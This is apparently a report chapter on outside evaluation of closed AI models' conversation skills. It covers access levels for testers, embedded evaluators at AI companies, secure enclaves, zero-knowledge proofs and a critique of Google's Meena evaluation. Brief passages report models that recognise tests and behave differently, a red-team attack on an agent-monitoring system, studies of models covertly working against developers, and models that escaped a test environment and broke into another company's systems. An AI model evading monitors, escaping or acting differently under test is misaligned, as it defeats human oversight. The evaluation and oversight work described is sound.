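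Arena's general releases are larger. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used two of them, which left 128,317 comparisons after the researchers removed those with no usable vote, an empty reply or missing data. They measured 13 features of each reply, such as length, lists, emoji and hedging. LMArena (2025) also reported releasing 1.5 million prompts for research. Prompts can help someone design a test, but judging how well a model talks requires its replies.

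Some organisations have good reasons to withhold conversations, as the UK AI Security Institute did with most of the persuasion transcripts. Removing names would protect some of the personal data in them, but would not stop anyone from using the text to train more persuasive models. In such cases, the developer can let a few outsiders read the full logs under supervision and publish what they find.

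## Giving outside testers supervised access

Outsiders who have only a model's conversation logs cannot ask it anything new. A developer can let chosen outsiders question the model without releasing it, on terms that both sides negotiate. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these terms into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, a tester with only three days will hardly have time to read hundreds of pages of documentation.

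Charnock and colleagues designed their scheme for testers who want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. With a few changes, it also works for testing conversation.

### What each level of access allows

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below. The last column applies them to dialogue.

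| Level | What the tester gets | What a dialogue tester could do |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model's replies and written reasoning, the system prompt, and filters that the tester can switch on and off | Hold live conversations, run static evaluations, and compare the model with people or other models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Token probabilities, control over how the model selects its words, the settings of the finished product, and a detailed account of the developer's own evaluations | Fix the settings, repeat the developer's measurement, and calculate perplexity |
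| AL3 (white-box) | The model's internal signals, full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Check whether published logs are typical, and look for signs that the model recognises tests |

AL1 is enough for most tests of conversation, because judges need only the replies. With it, Doğruöz and Skantze could have tried their 16 kinds of conversation on Meena instead of settling for BlenderBot. The tester also sees the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before every conversation. These can greatly change a result, as GPT-4.5's persona did in the Turing test.

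Safety testers often want versions of the model that never learned to refuse harmful requests, so that they can see the worst it can do. But someone testing conversation usually wants exactly the version that users will get.

AL2 also lets testers control sampling. A language model picks each token partly at random, and its sampling settings determine how strongly it favours the most likely ones. A tester who fixes these settings and repeats each opening ten times can see how much the replies vary by chance. Changing one setting at a time shows that setting's effect. An outsider with this control could have tried BlenderBot's minimum reply length on Meena.

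When the answer is short, testers can use token probabilities instead of asking the same question many times. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model answers "yes" when someone asks whether it has feelings. If it does so half the time, an estimate from 100 tries has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the answer always begins with "yes" or "no", the probability that the first token is "yes" gives the rate from a single query. This is less useful for ordinary chat, where the same answer can be worded in thousands of ways.

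Calculating perplexity requires slightly more access than AL2 provides. Charnock and colleagues describe access to the probabilities of tokens the model itself produces, whereas perplexity depends on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens a person wrote. A tester who wants to calculate it should have access to those probabilities included in the agreement.

Few claims about conversation require AL3. Its most useful part may be the internal transcripts, since a tester who had read all of them could tell readers whether the published ones were typical. White-box access might also help with evaluation awareness, which is the term Apollo Research (2026), a group that studies deception by AI models, uses for a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability may behave differently in the test. A stranger who types "Hi!" and then chats for exactly 14 turns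 gives the model a fairly good clue that it is in a dialogue study.

None of the three levels includes a promise to keep one version unchanged and available, though Charnock and colleagues consider stable access important for repeating a test. A dialogue tester should ask for this promise separately, and it has to cover the system prompt, filters and settings as well as the weights. Otherwise, if the score changes in the second week, the tester can't tell whether a new model, new instructions or chance caused the change.

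### Legal requirements and time

Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code does not define this term in detail, but it states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two further requirements. The European code obliges signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. Both sets of rules are about severe risks. The risk in the European code closest to conversation is probably harmful manipulation,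 so a developer could follow all of these rules without letting any outsider check how well its model talks.

Testers have often had much less than four weeks. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. In that time, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

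Some dialogue tests would fit into a week. A test with 50 conversations of each of 16 kinds would need 800 conversations. At 15 minutes each, these would take 200 hours, which a hundred people could complete in a day. Judges could work on the logs after the access ended if the tester was allowed to keep them. But a memory test with five sessions over two weeks can't be shortened to one week, because the gaps between sessions are part of what it measures.

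More time also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model during the four weeks and release a different version from the one tested. Repeating a small part of the test on release day would show whether the difference mattered.

### Who gets access

Outside testers usually get remote access to a model before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests from GPT-4 onwards. For GPT-5, some testers received early versions without safeguards, and others could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI also invited experts to try their own biology scenarios with a model that answered any request, then rate how useful its guidance was. As in some dialogue tests, the same people talked with the model and rated it, but here the ratings were meant to assess danger.

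OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with two government testers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI describes testing a model repeatedly, for example after the developer adds a new tool or lets the model take in longer texts. A dialogue tester would also have reason to retest then, since a model that can take in more of a conversation may contradict itself less.

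METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, labels its evaluations of closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. It evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are public, without company involvement.

Early in 2026, METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and supplied non-public information about how the company used and monitored them. METR wanted to find out whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission.

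Embedded assessors go further by working inside the company. The first such assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that these investigators could not question the model involved.

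In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving it. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

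OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the plan:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model receives rewards for good results.
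- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is analysing OpenAI's models mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

None of the four is testing how well a model holds an ordinary conversation, but Goodfire's work shows how quickly access has deepened. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

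### Scope, publication and redaction

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. This gives developers strong influence over the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The 2026 agreements are more open about their terms than most. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what the company may and may not do.

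| Arrangement | Scope | Who may publish | What the developer may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pre-release tests, terms from 2025 | A risk area, which testers examine with their own methods | The testers, after OpenAI approves the text in writing | Confidential information, including replies from unreleased models |
| METR's pilot with four developers | Risks from AI agents inside the companies | METR, without company approval | Any non-public information about the company |
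| METR at Anthropic, first report | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | METR | Any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about models working against their developers | Apollo Research, in two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected tests that OpenAI runs on its models | Transluce, but only results on released models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

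Developers make the final decision on scope in most of these cases. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge whether the limits affected its conclusions. METR sets its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the one training run that the agreement covers.

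Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the removed details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and that evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

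The earlier pilot had a different weakness. Companies could not block METR's public report, but any of them could have left without METR revealing it. Suppose ten developers commission tests, and five models do well and five badly. If three of the developers with bad results withdraw silently, five of the seven published reports (71%) are favourable instead of 50%, which misleads readers even if every report is honest.

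### The dispute over conditions

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They argued that an embedded evaluation is credible only if the company cannot interfere with it, and asked for at least the following:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
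2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, which may reveal where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that does not depend on the company's goodwill.
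5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI's programme does not meet the last condition. Transluce described its access as "not comparable" to that of employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argued that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary programme but agreed that it fell short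 of the September promise.

The independence of outside testers is also disputed. OpenAI offers to pay its pre-release testers regardless of what they find, and some decline. METR accepts access and free use of the models, but no payment. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is not enough, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some of its people have close social ties to AI companies. METR has itself disclosed such ties. It has also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the four-company pilot, where it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour counts in its favour, but a group that needs to be invited back has a reason to be tactful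 even if it is unpaid.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises a separate objection, that testing only the final version comes too late, and gives three reasons. A dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by questioning the model. And a model that recognises a test may hide how it would otherwise behave.

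This is a good argument about safety, but only the last reason applies much to conversation. If a developer claims that its new model talks well, the final version is the right one to test because it is the one people will use. Testing an earlier version could show how the model improved, but it could not confirm the claim.

Access can also produce little useful evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure useful results once companies have let evaluators in. EconoTimes reports a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. For example, full access to Meena's small talk would not have supported a claim about how it handles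 quarrels.

Developers cite security and confidentiality. Anthropic argues that some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions rather than publishing the information itself. Charnock and colleagues agree that the risk is serious, since token probabilities can reveal facts about a model's internal structure and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. They also note that providing access takes staff time. But other industries manage similar problems with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide AL2. Secure enclaves could reduce the risk further.

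*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security hole, but in a dialogue test a developer could use it to train away the particular faults the tester had found. The published result would then describe a model that nobody uses, and the tester would need to repeat the test with new conversations.

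The security argument against outside access is weaker for ordinary conversation than for most of what safety assessors see. A few hundred chats about holidays and quarrels reveal much less about how a company built its model than token probabilities or training records do. Testers may well find the model dull, which would embarrass the company but not put its security at risk.

### What a dialogue test would also need

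Existing agreements are written for a small team of experts. OpenAI has to approve every Transluce employee who works on the assessment, which is practical for a handful of people, but a test of conversation needs hundreds of ordinary people to talk with the model and judge its replies. OpenAI's published contract terms make those replies confidential while the model is unreleased, so each participant would probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement.

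Developers who wanted the results of such tests have let outsiders use models that were otherwise unavailable. Google let patients talk with AMIE under supervision, and several companies let the public try unreleased models on Arena under code names. A tester could invite people to a supervised room or give them access under a neutral label. The tester should recruit the participants, so that they are not the company's own employees. The participants should also talk with human partners or public models through the same interface, so that they can't easily tell which partner is the new model.

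The tester needs a version of the model with the same system prompt, filters, memory and sampling settings as the finished product. A safety tester may learn more from a version without some of these, but its conversations will differ from the ones users have. If the developer doesn't plan to release the model, it should say which configuration its claim refers to.

Permission to publish the logs is likely to be the hardest term to get. OpenAI's contracts treat replies from an unreleased version as confidential, even if the company has since released another version of the same model, so the tester needs written approval to publish them. In one of the published contract excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. People deciding whether to believe a launch announcement could therefore wait two years for the logs.

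Transluce's terms are stricter on this point because they prohibit publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Google had offered Meena to outsiders on those terms, they could have talked with it for six weeks but could not have told the public how it performed.

A dialogue tester should agree on the terms of publication with the developer before the first conversation. The agreement could set a date for releasing the logs and let the developer remove only personal data and specific kinds of dangerous content. Participants would also have to consent to publication. If both sides announced the test beforehand, readers would expect a result, so the developer could not withdraw silently.

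## Testing in a sealed computing environment

Anyone who tests a closed model through the developer's service has to send the developer every question. The developer could then train its next model on those questions, on purpose or because logs from the service ended up in the training data. Testers could keep the questions secret by running the model on their own computers, but the developer would have to give them the weights, which few developers are willing to do.

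Test questions often leak. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaks in about half of 31 models, and another in which leaks inflated scores more for larger models. Open-ended dialogue has no answer key to memorise, but a developer who knew the openings in a static evaluation could pay writers for an excellent reply to each one and train the model on them. The model would then score well without being any better at talking with people.

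The simplest protection is a contract in which the developer promises not to keep logs, though it could still keep them by accident. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes how this benchmarking consortium protects AILuminate, a safety test with 24,000 human-written questions. MLCommons runs the test privately and keeps some questions in reserve to replace others. But a reserve question is no longer secret once a developer's service has received it. A trusted institution could hold the test instead. NIST, the US standards agency, has announced a "sequestered" testbed for trying models on hidden data, starting with image analysis. A developer would have to trust such an institution with its model.

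### How a secure enclave works

Secure enclaves can protect both the weights and the questions without a trusted institution in the middle. Trask and colleagues describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
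2. The developer or the tester rents a machine with such a chip from a cloud company and starts the enclave. The chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Whoever rented the machine can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. As the software loads, the machine computes a fingerprint of each layer, from the operating system up to the test program. The chip signs the list of fingerprints. This signed report is called an attestation.
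4. The developer and the tester each compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to use. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild it and check that the fingerprint matches.
5. Each side sends its part through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester sends the questions and any code for analysing the replies.
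6. The test runs only after both sides have approved it. The enclave sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it, then shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

Either side may want to hide part of its code, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side hide parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list includes basic operations such as adding and multiplying large tables of numbers, but nothing that can send data over a network. The tester can then be fairly sure that the hidden code keeps the questions inside the enclave, without learning how the model works.

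The cloud company would need the chip manufacturer's help to break a properly built enclave, unless the software had a bug or the chip's secret keys leaked.

### The August 2026 pilot

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried testing in a sealed environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the trial used GPT-2, an open-source model, in place of Anthropic's own. The test was five rows from a biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

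Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, presented it as a way to end the choice between exposing the questions and exposing the weights. The participants contributed the following:

- **Google** supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the cloud service on which the enclave ran.
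- **MLCommons** supplied AILuminate questions from its reserve, which no model had ever processed.
- **AVERI**, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, ran the test with those questions and judged the replies.
- **Singapore's AI Safety Institute** ran a separate test with its own secret questions, about harmful content in Singapore.
- **OpenMined** supplied PySyft, the software through which the two sides submitted and approved their parts.

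The AILuminate questions were meant to provoke harmful replies about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. *Double Blind Evals*, which AVERI staff co-wrote, doesn't give the number of questions or any scores. The pilot is evidence that such a test can be run, but without scores, readers can't learn from it how safe Gemini is.

Trask and colleagues don't give a price either. The test used one machine with a single NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip. They put the extra computing at under 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and didn't measure it themselves. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a designer's account of work on OpenMined's tools, also found that people struggled more with governance and understanding the security guarantees than with computing.

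A larger model would need more hardware. The chip in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take at least 20 such chips. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of machines next.

The pilot fell short of the design in three ways:

- Gemini relied on Google's own unpublished functions, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Google told AVERI this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.
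- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because Google's private signing keys go into each build.
- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

These are serious gaps, because an enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that owns the computers. Here, Google owned the computers, made the model, wrote code that AVERI could not fully inspect, and confirmed that the enclave was genuine. There is no sign that Google read the questions, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* goes too far in stating that Google was unable to see them, since AVERI had to take part of this on trust. Half of the technical report's 30 authors are affiliated with Google, so they deserve credit for disclosing the gaps, but nobody independent has yet examined the setup. Running the enclave on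 another company's cloud, with someone other than Google checking the attestation, would fix part of the problem.

### Why "double-blind" is a misleading name

The Google pilot was "double-blind" only in the sense that neither side could see what the other was keeping secret. AVERI's staff knew they were testing a Gemini model when they judged its replies. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors treating them know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, which prevents their expectations from affecting the result.

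The name has already confused people. AI Builders Digest (2026), a newsletter, wrongly reported that human raters had scored replies without knowing which company's model had written them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, calls much the same arrangement a "verifiable clean room", which is less catchy but doesn't suggest that the raters were blinded.

A dialogue test needs to keep its questions secret from the developer and hide from raters which replies came from the developer's model. An enclave can keep the questions secret, but it can't stop a rater who admires Google from favoring Google's model. The tester could blind the raters by mixing the sealed model's replies with replies from people and public models before anyone rates them.

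### Zero-knowledge proofs of a result

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. For a model evaluation, the secret is the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights W and a random number r. The code does not reveal the weights, and the developer cannot later find different weights that match it. After the test, the developer proves that it knows a W and an r for which all of the following hold:

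commitment = Commit(W, r)

reply to question i = Model(W, question i), for every question

score = average of Grade(reply to question i)

The commitment, the rules for running the model and the score are public. The developer's software makes the proof by turning every step of the model's arithmetic into equations and showing that they all hold. A reader can check the proof in seconds on an ordinary computer, without trusting a chip manufacturer or a cloud company. The reader still has to trust that the mathematics behind the proof is sound and that the proof software has no serious bugs.

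The proof usually works with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the weights, and the model the proof covers may differ slightly from the one people use. If the developer controlled the random numbers that decide the model's choice of words, it could also try many and keep the replies that made the model look best. The tester should therefore help choose the random numbers after the developer has committed to the weights.

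The larger drawback is that the developer sees the questions, because it has to run the model on them. A commitment made beforehand proves that the developer did not change that model after seeing the test. But the developer can train its next model on the questions, so the tester will need new ones.

Proofs are also slow to produce. With zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang presented in 2024, proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model through a text took just under 15 minutes. Running the model on the same text takes less than a second on a modern AI chip, so the proof takes more than a thousand times as long. One pass can cover a whole short conversation, because the text is already written when the proof is made. Proving a hundred such conversations would take about 25 hours.

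If proving time rose in proportion to model size, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, would need more than two days per conversation and over seven months for a hundred. This estimate is rough because developers can spread the work over many chips, newer methods may be faster, and many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. But for the largest models, proving a whole evaluation this way would still be a major project.

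| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom or what readers must trust** | The chip manufacturer, the cloud company not to collude with it, and the enclave's software | The mathematics and the proof software |
| **Who can see the questions** | Only the tester, if the enclave works | The developer and the tester |
| **Extra computing** | Under 5%, according to NVIDIA | More than a thousandfold with zkLLM |
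| **Main practical obstacle** | Contracts and code review | Computing cost |

A tester who wants to reuse secret questions needs an enclave. A proof is better when the questions are already public and readers have no reason to trust the companies that supply the computers.

### Sealing a conversation

A static evaluation fits easily into an enclave because the tester can load all the openings at once, but someone still has to judge the replies. Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method shows only summary numbers leaving the enclave, but in the pilot AVERI decrypted the replies and its staff read them. A dialogue tester could likewise decrypt the replies and have hired raters judge them. The replies should go only to the tester, since the developer could often guess the questions from them.

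The model's replies contain far too little text to leak its weights. A thousand conversations with 14 model replies of 100 characters each come to 1.4 megabytes, about a millionth of the size of Kimi K3's weights. More realistic risks for the developer are that raters might reveal how an unreleased model talks, or that a rival might train on its replies. Confidentiality agreements can reduce these risks, but an enclave can't enforce them.

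Testing live conversation is harder but should be possible. Each participant would exchange messages with the model in the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave would have to run for hours and return replies quickly. The tester would have to watch for distressed participants, because the developer could not see the chats.

Secrecy is less useful in a live test, since nobody can train a model on a remark that a participant hasn't made yet. The attestation may be more useful, because it lets the tester check that the same software handled every conversation and that no employee was improving the replies. The tester would still want to keep some things secret, such as the scenarios given to participants.

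If the developer won't let any replies out, an automated judge can grade them inside the enclave. MLCommons already uses specialised models to grade AILuminate replies outside an enclave, but warns that automatic grading of subjective qualities adds noise. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations (2026)* describes Qwen3-8B checking other models' text on an H100 with its enclave features switched on. To avoid bias, Qwen3-8B came from a different company than the models it supervised.

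The tester can also put a simulated user in the enclave to produce whole conversations with no person involved. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a similar arrangement for analysing data from people's devices. A service running in an enclave releases the decryption keys only to approved programs, so no person can read the data. The same method would keep test conversations hidden from both the developer and the tester.

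The drawback is that nobody would notice faults the judge missed, or be able to label the model's replies to measure the judge's errors. A reasonable compromise would be to run 2,000 simulated conversations in the enclave, have the judge grade them all, and release 100 to the tester's raters. The enclave's program would choose the 100 at random, so neither side could select conversations that suited it.

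Zero-knowledge proofs can't cover human ratings, because a rater's opinion isn't a computation, but they could still show that the replies came from the model the developer committed to. The developer could host live conversations, save the logs and later prove the replies in a sample that the tester chooses at random. If an employee had secretly written replies in 10 out of 100 conversations, a sample of 20 would expose at least one of those 10 about 90% of the time.

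### What a sealed result leaves open

A bad test is still bad if it runs in an enclave or comes with a proof. Keeping the questions secret even makes a bad test harder to spot, because readers can't see what the tester asked the model. The tester could publish each set of questions after retiring it, or let independent experts read the questions earlier.

Readers also need to know which model the tester ran. The attestation that Trask and colleagues describe covers the software, but the weights arrive afterwards and need a separate fingerprint. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, AVERI could have sent some unimportant questions to both the sealed model and Google's public service and compared the replies. This check isn't possible for an unreleased model because it has no public version.

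A fingerprint would identify the tested weights, but the developer could still release different ones, or release the same weights with new hidden instructions and filters. To rule this out, the developer could run the released model in an enclave too and publish an attestation that covers the weights, instructions and filters. Users could then check that all three matched those in the test. An easier check is to save some of the model's replies during the sealed test and send the same openings to the public service on release day. With random word choice turned off, the replies should be nearly identical. This uses up those openings, so the tester should set some aside for this check.

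## Checking a published result

Sealed tests and supervised access are still rare, so most people who want to check a claim about a closed model have only the developer's paper and any material released with it. Google's paper on Meena is good to practise on because it describes the methods in detail, including the awkward parts. The paper's main claim was that the full version of Meena scored 79% on SSA (the average of the share of replies that make sense and the share that are specific), compared with 56% for the best rival chatbots and 86% for people.

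### Missing materials

A reader should first check whether anyone else could repeat the measurement. Google published conversation logs but did not release the model, the conversation openings from its static evaluation, or the exact questions it asked raters.

An outsider could build a rough imitation of the openings. Adiwardana and colleagues began with 315 single messages, taken from sources such as an earlier chatbot paper and Loebner Prize transcripts from 2014 to 2018, and extended them into 500 two-turn and 662 three-turn openings. But if another chatbot scored 70% on the imitation, nobody could tell whether that chatbot was worse than Meena or the imitation was harder.

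It also matters when the developer chose its measure, because a developer who tries several can keep the one that makes its model look best. Google guarded against this by running pilot studies and settling on its two questions before it tested any of the chatbots. But it then used SSA to tune Meena. For example, it tried 1, 20 and 400 candidate replies per turn and kept 20, with which Meena scored about 10 points higher than with 1.

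### Unequal treatment of rivals

Google tested its rivals under different conditions. The table follows the description in the paper and gives scores from live conversations:

| Chatbot | How Google reached it | Conversations | Who talked with it | Who labelled the replies | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (full) | Its own model | 100 | Crowd workers | The same workers | 79% |
| Cleverbot | A connection for other companies' software | 195 | Crowd workers | The same workers | 56% |
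| Mitsuku | The free website | 100 | 43 Google volunteers | Five other workers per reply | 56% |
| DialoGPT | Published weights, with Google's own code for choosing replies | 300 | Crowd workers | The same workers | 48% |
| XiaoIce | The public app | 119 | 29 Google volunteers | Five other workers per reply | 31% |

Mitsuku was famous for winning the Loebner Prize, but Pandorabots told Google that the version on its website was not the one that had competed. Google disclosed this in the paper and The Register (2020) reported it, whereas MIT Technology Review introduced Mitsuku as a Loebner winner and gave the scores of 79% and 56% side by side. A version built to seem human in a contest might have done better on Google's questions.

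The test conditions were worse for XiaoIce. Google had no clear way to reset it between conversations, so it may have carried over information from the previous volunteer. Most of the volunteers also shared one account on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and sometimes chatted less than an hour apart. The XiaoIce team told Google that both practices harmed the chatbot's performance, and that Weibo had recently been running a limited version expected to give worse replies. XiaoIce's developers had also designed it to keep users coming back over a long period, which a single chat does not measure.

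The different ways of labelling replies probably mattered less. Majority voting lowers scores that are already low, so it could have hurt XiaoIce, whose specificity was only 17%. The published agreement figures show roughly how much. Raters disagreed about specificity 19% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.40. Disagreement by chance would therefore have been

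D_e = 0.19 / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.32

If individual raters call a share q of the replies specific, two of them will disagree by chance about 2q(1 − q) of the time. Setting this equal to 0.32 gives a q of about 20%. The vote therefore lowered XiaoIce's specificity by about three points and its SSA by about one and a half, much less than the gap between it and Meena.

Microsoft had published the DialoGPT model but not its program for choosing replies, so Google wrote a simple version from the description. Google's version also lacked the second model that Microsoft used to rank candidate replies. Meena did rank its candidates, which raised its score by about 10 points. Adding 10 points to DialoGPT's 48% would still leave it far behind Meena, though a different ranking method might have helped it more or less. Google picked the larger of two DialoGPT models because it seemed better in longer conversations,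 although Microsoft had reported that the smaller one did best on single replies.

Cleverbot is the fairest comparison because the same kind of workers talked with both chatbots and labelled their replies in the same way. Meena scored 23 points higher. The paper therefore supports the claim that Meena beat at least one established chatbot by a wide margin on Google's measure. It does not show how Meena would have compared with XiaoIce or Mitsuku at their best.

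Companies still had this problem when Google announced Gemini in late 2023. According to Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, Google showed Gemini Ultra 32 worked examples and GPT-4 only five when it compared them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Microsoft responded by prompting GPT-4 in a more elaborate way, which put GPT-4 0.06 points ahead, but it could not try the same prompts on Gemini Ultra because it had no access to that model. Interconnects called the numbers "marketing, not science". Readers of a comparison with a rival should check how much effort the developer put into getting the best out of each model.

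### Who talked with Meena?

According to Google's paper, crowd workers held the conversations with Meena, but according to Roller and colleagues, Google employees held the published ones. Adiwardana and Luong called the Meena conversations crowd-sourced in the announcement. This is weak evidence that crowd workers held them, because Adiwardana and Luong used the same term for the conversations with Mitsuku and XiaoIce, which were held by volunteers from inside the company, according to the paper.

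Who speaks first is a better clue. Google's volunteers opened their chats with Mitsuku and XiaoIce by typing "Hi!", while the chatbot went first in chats with crowd workers. The person opens conversation 43 of the published Meena logs, which fits the volunteers' pattern. The paper's acknowledgements also thank volunteers for collecting conversations "with various chatbots".

Both accounts could be true. Crowd workers may have held the conversations that produced the score, and Google employees the ones that were published. This is a guess, but the paper does mention "evaluation and conversation collection" for the full version of Meena, as if they were two activities. If the guess is right, the published logs are not the conversations behind the 79%, and an outsider who relabelled every reply in them would not be checking Google's score.

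In Amazon's first contest for conversational chatbots, both employees and ordinary users rated the entrants. Ji and colleagues report that the employees' ratings averaged 20% lower, which suggests that employees do not favor their own company's chatbot. The two groups' overall scores had a correlation of 0.93, so employees may rank chatbots in much the same order as the public while giving different absolute scores. That difference matters when comparing Meena's 79% with people's 86%, because the comparison depends on absolute scores from different groups of raters.

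The crowd workers weren't fully blind either. Google told them they would be chatting with an experimental chatbot, while the volunteers who supplied the human score knew they were talking with another person. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes say odd things to a chatbot to test its limits. Meena may therefore have faced harder conversations than the human volunteers did.

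### The margin of error

When a paper reports a percentage p from n independent judgements, a reader can calculate an approximate 95% margin of error with

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

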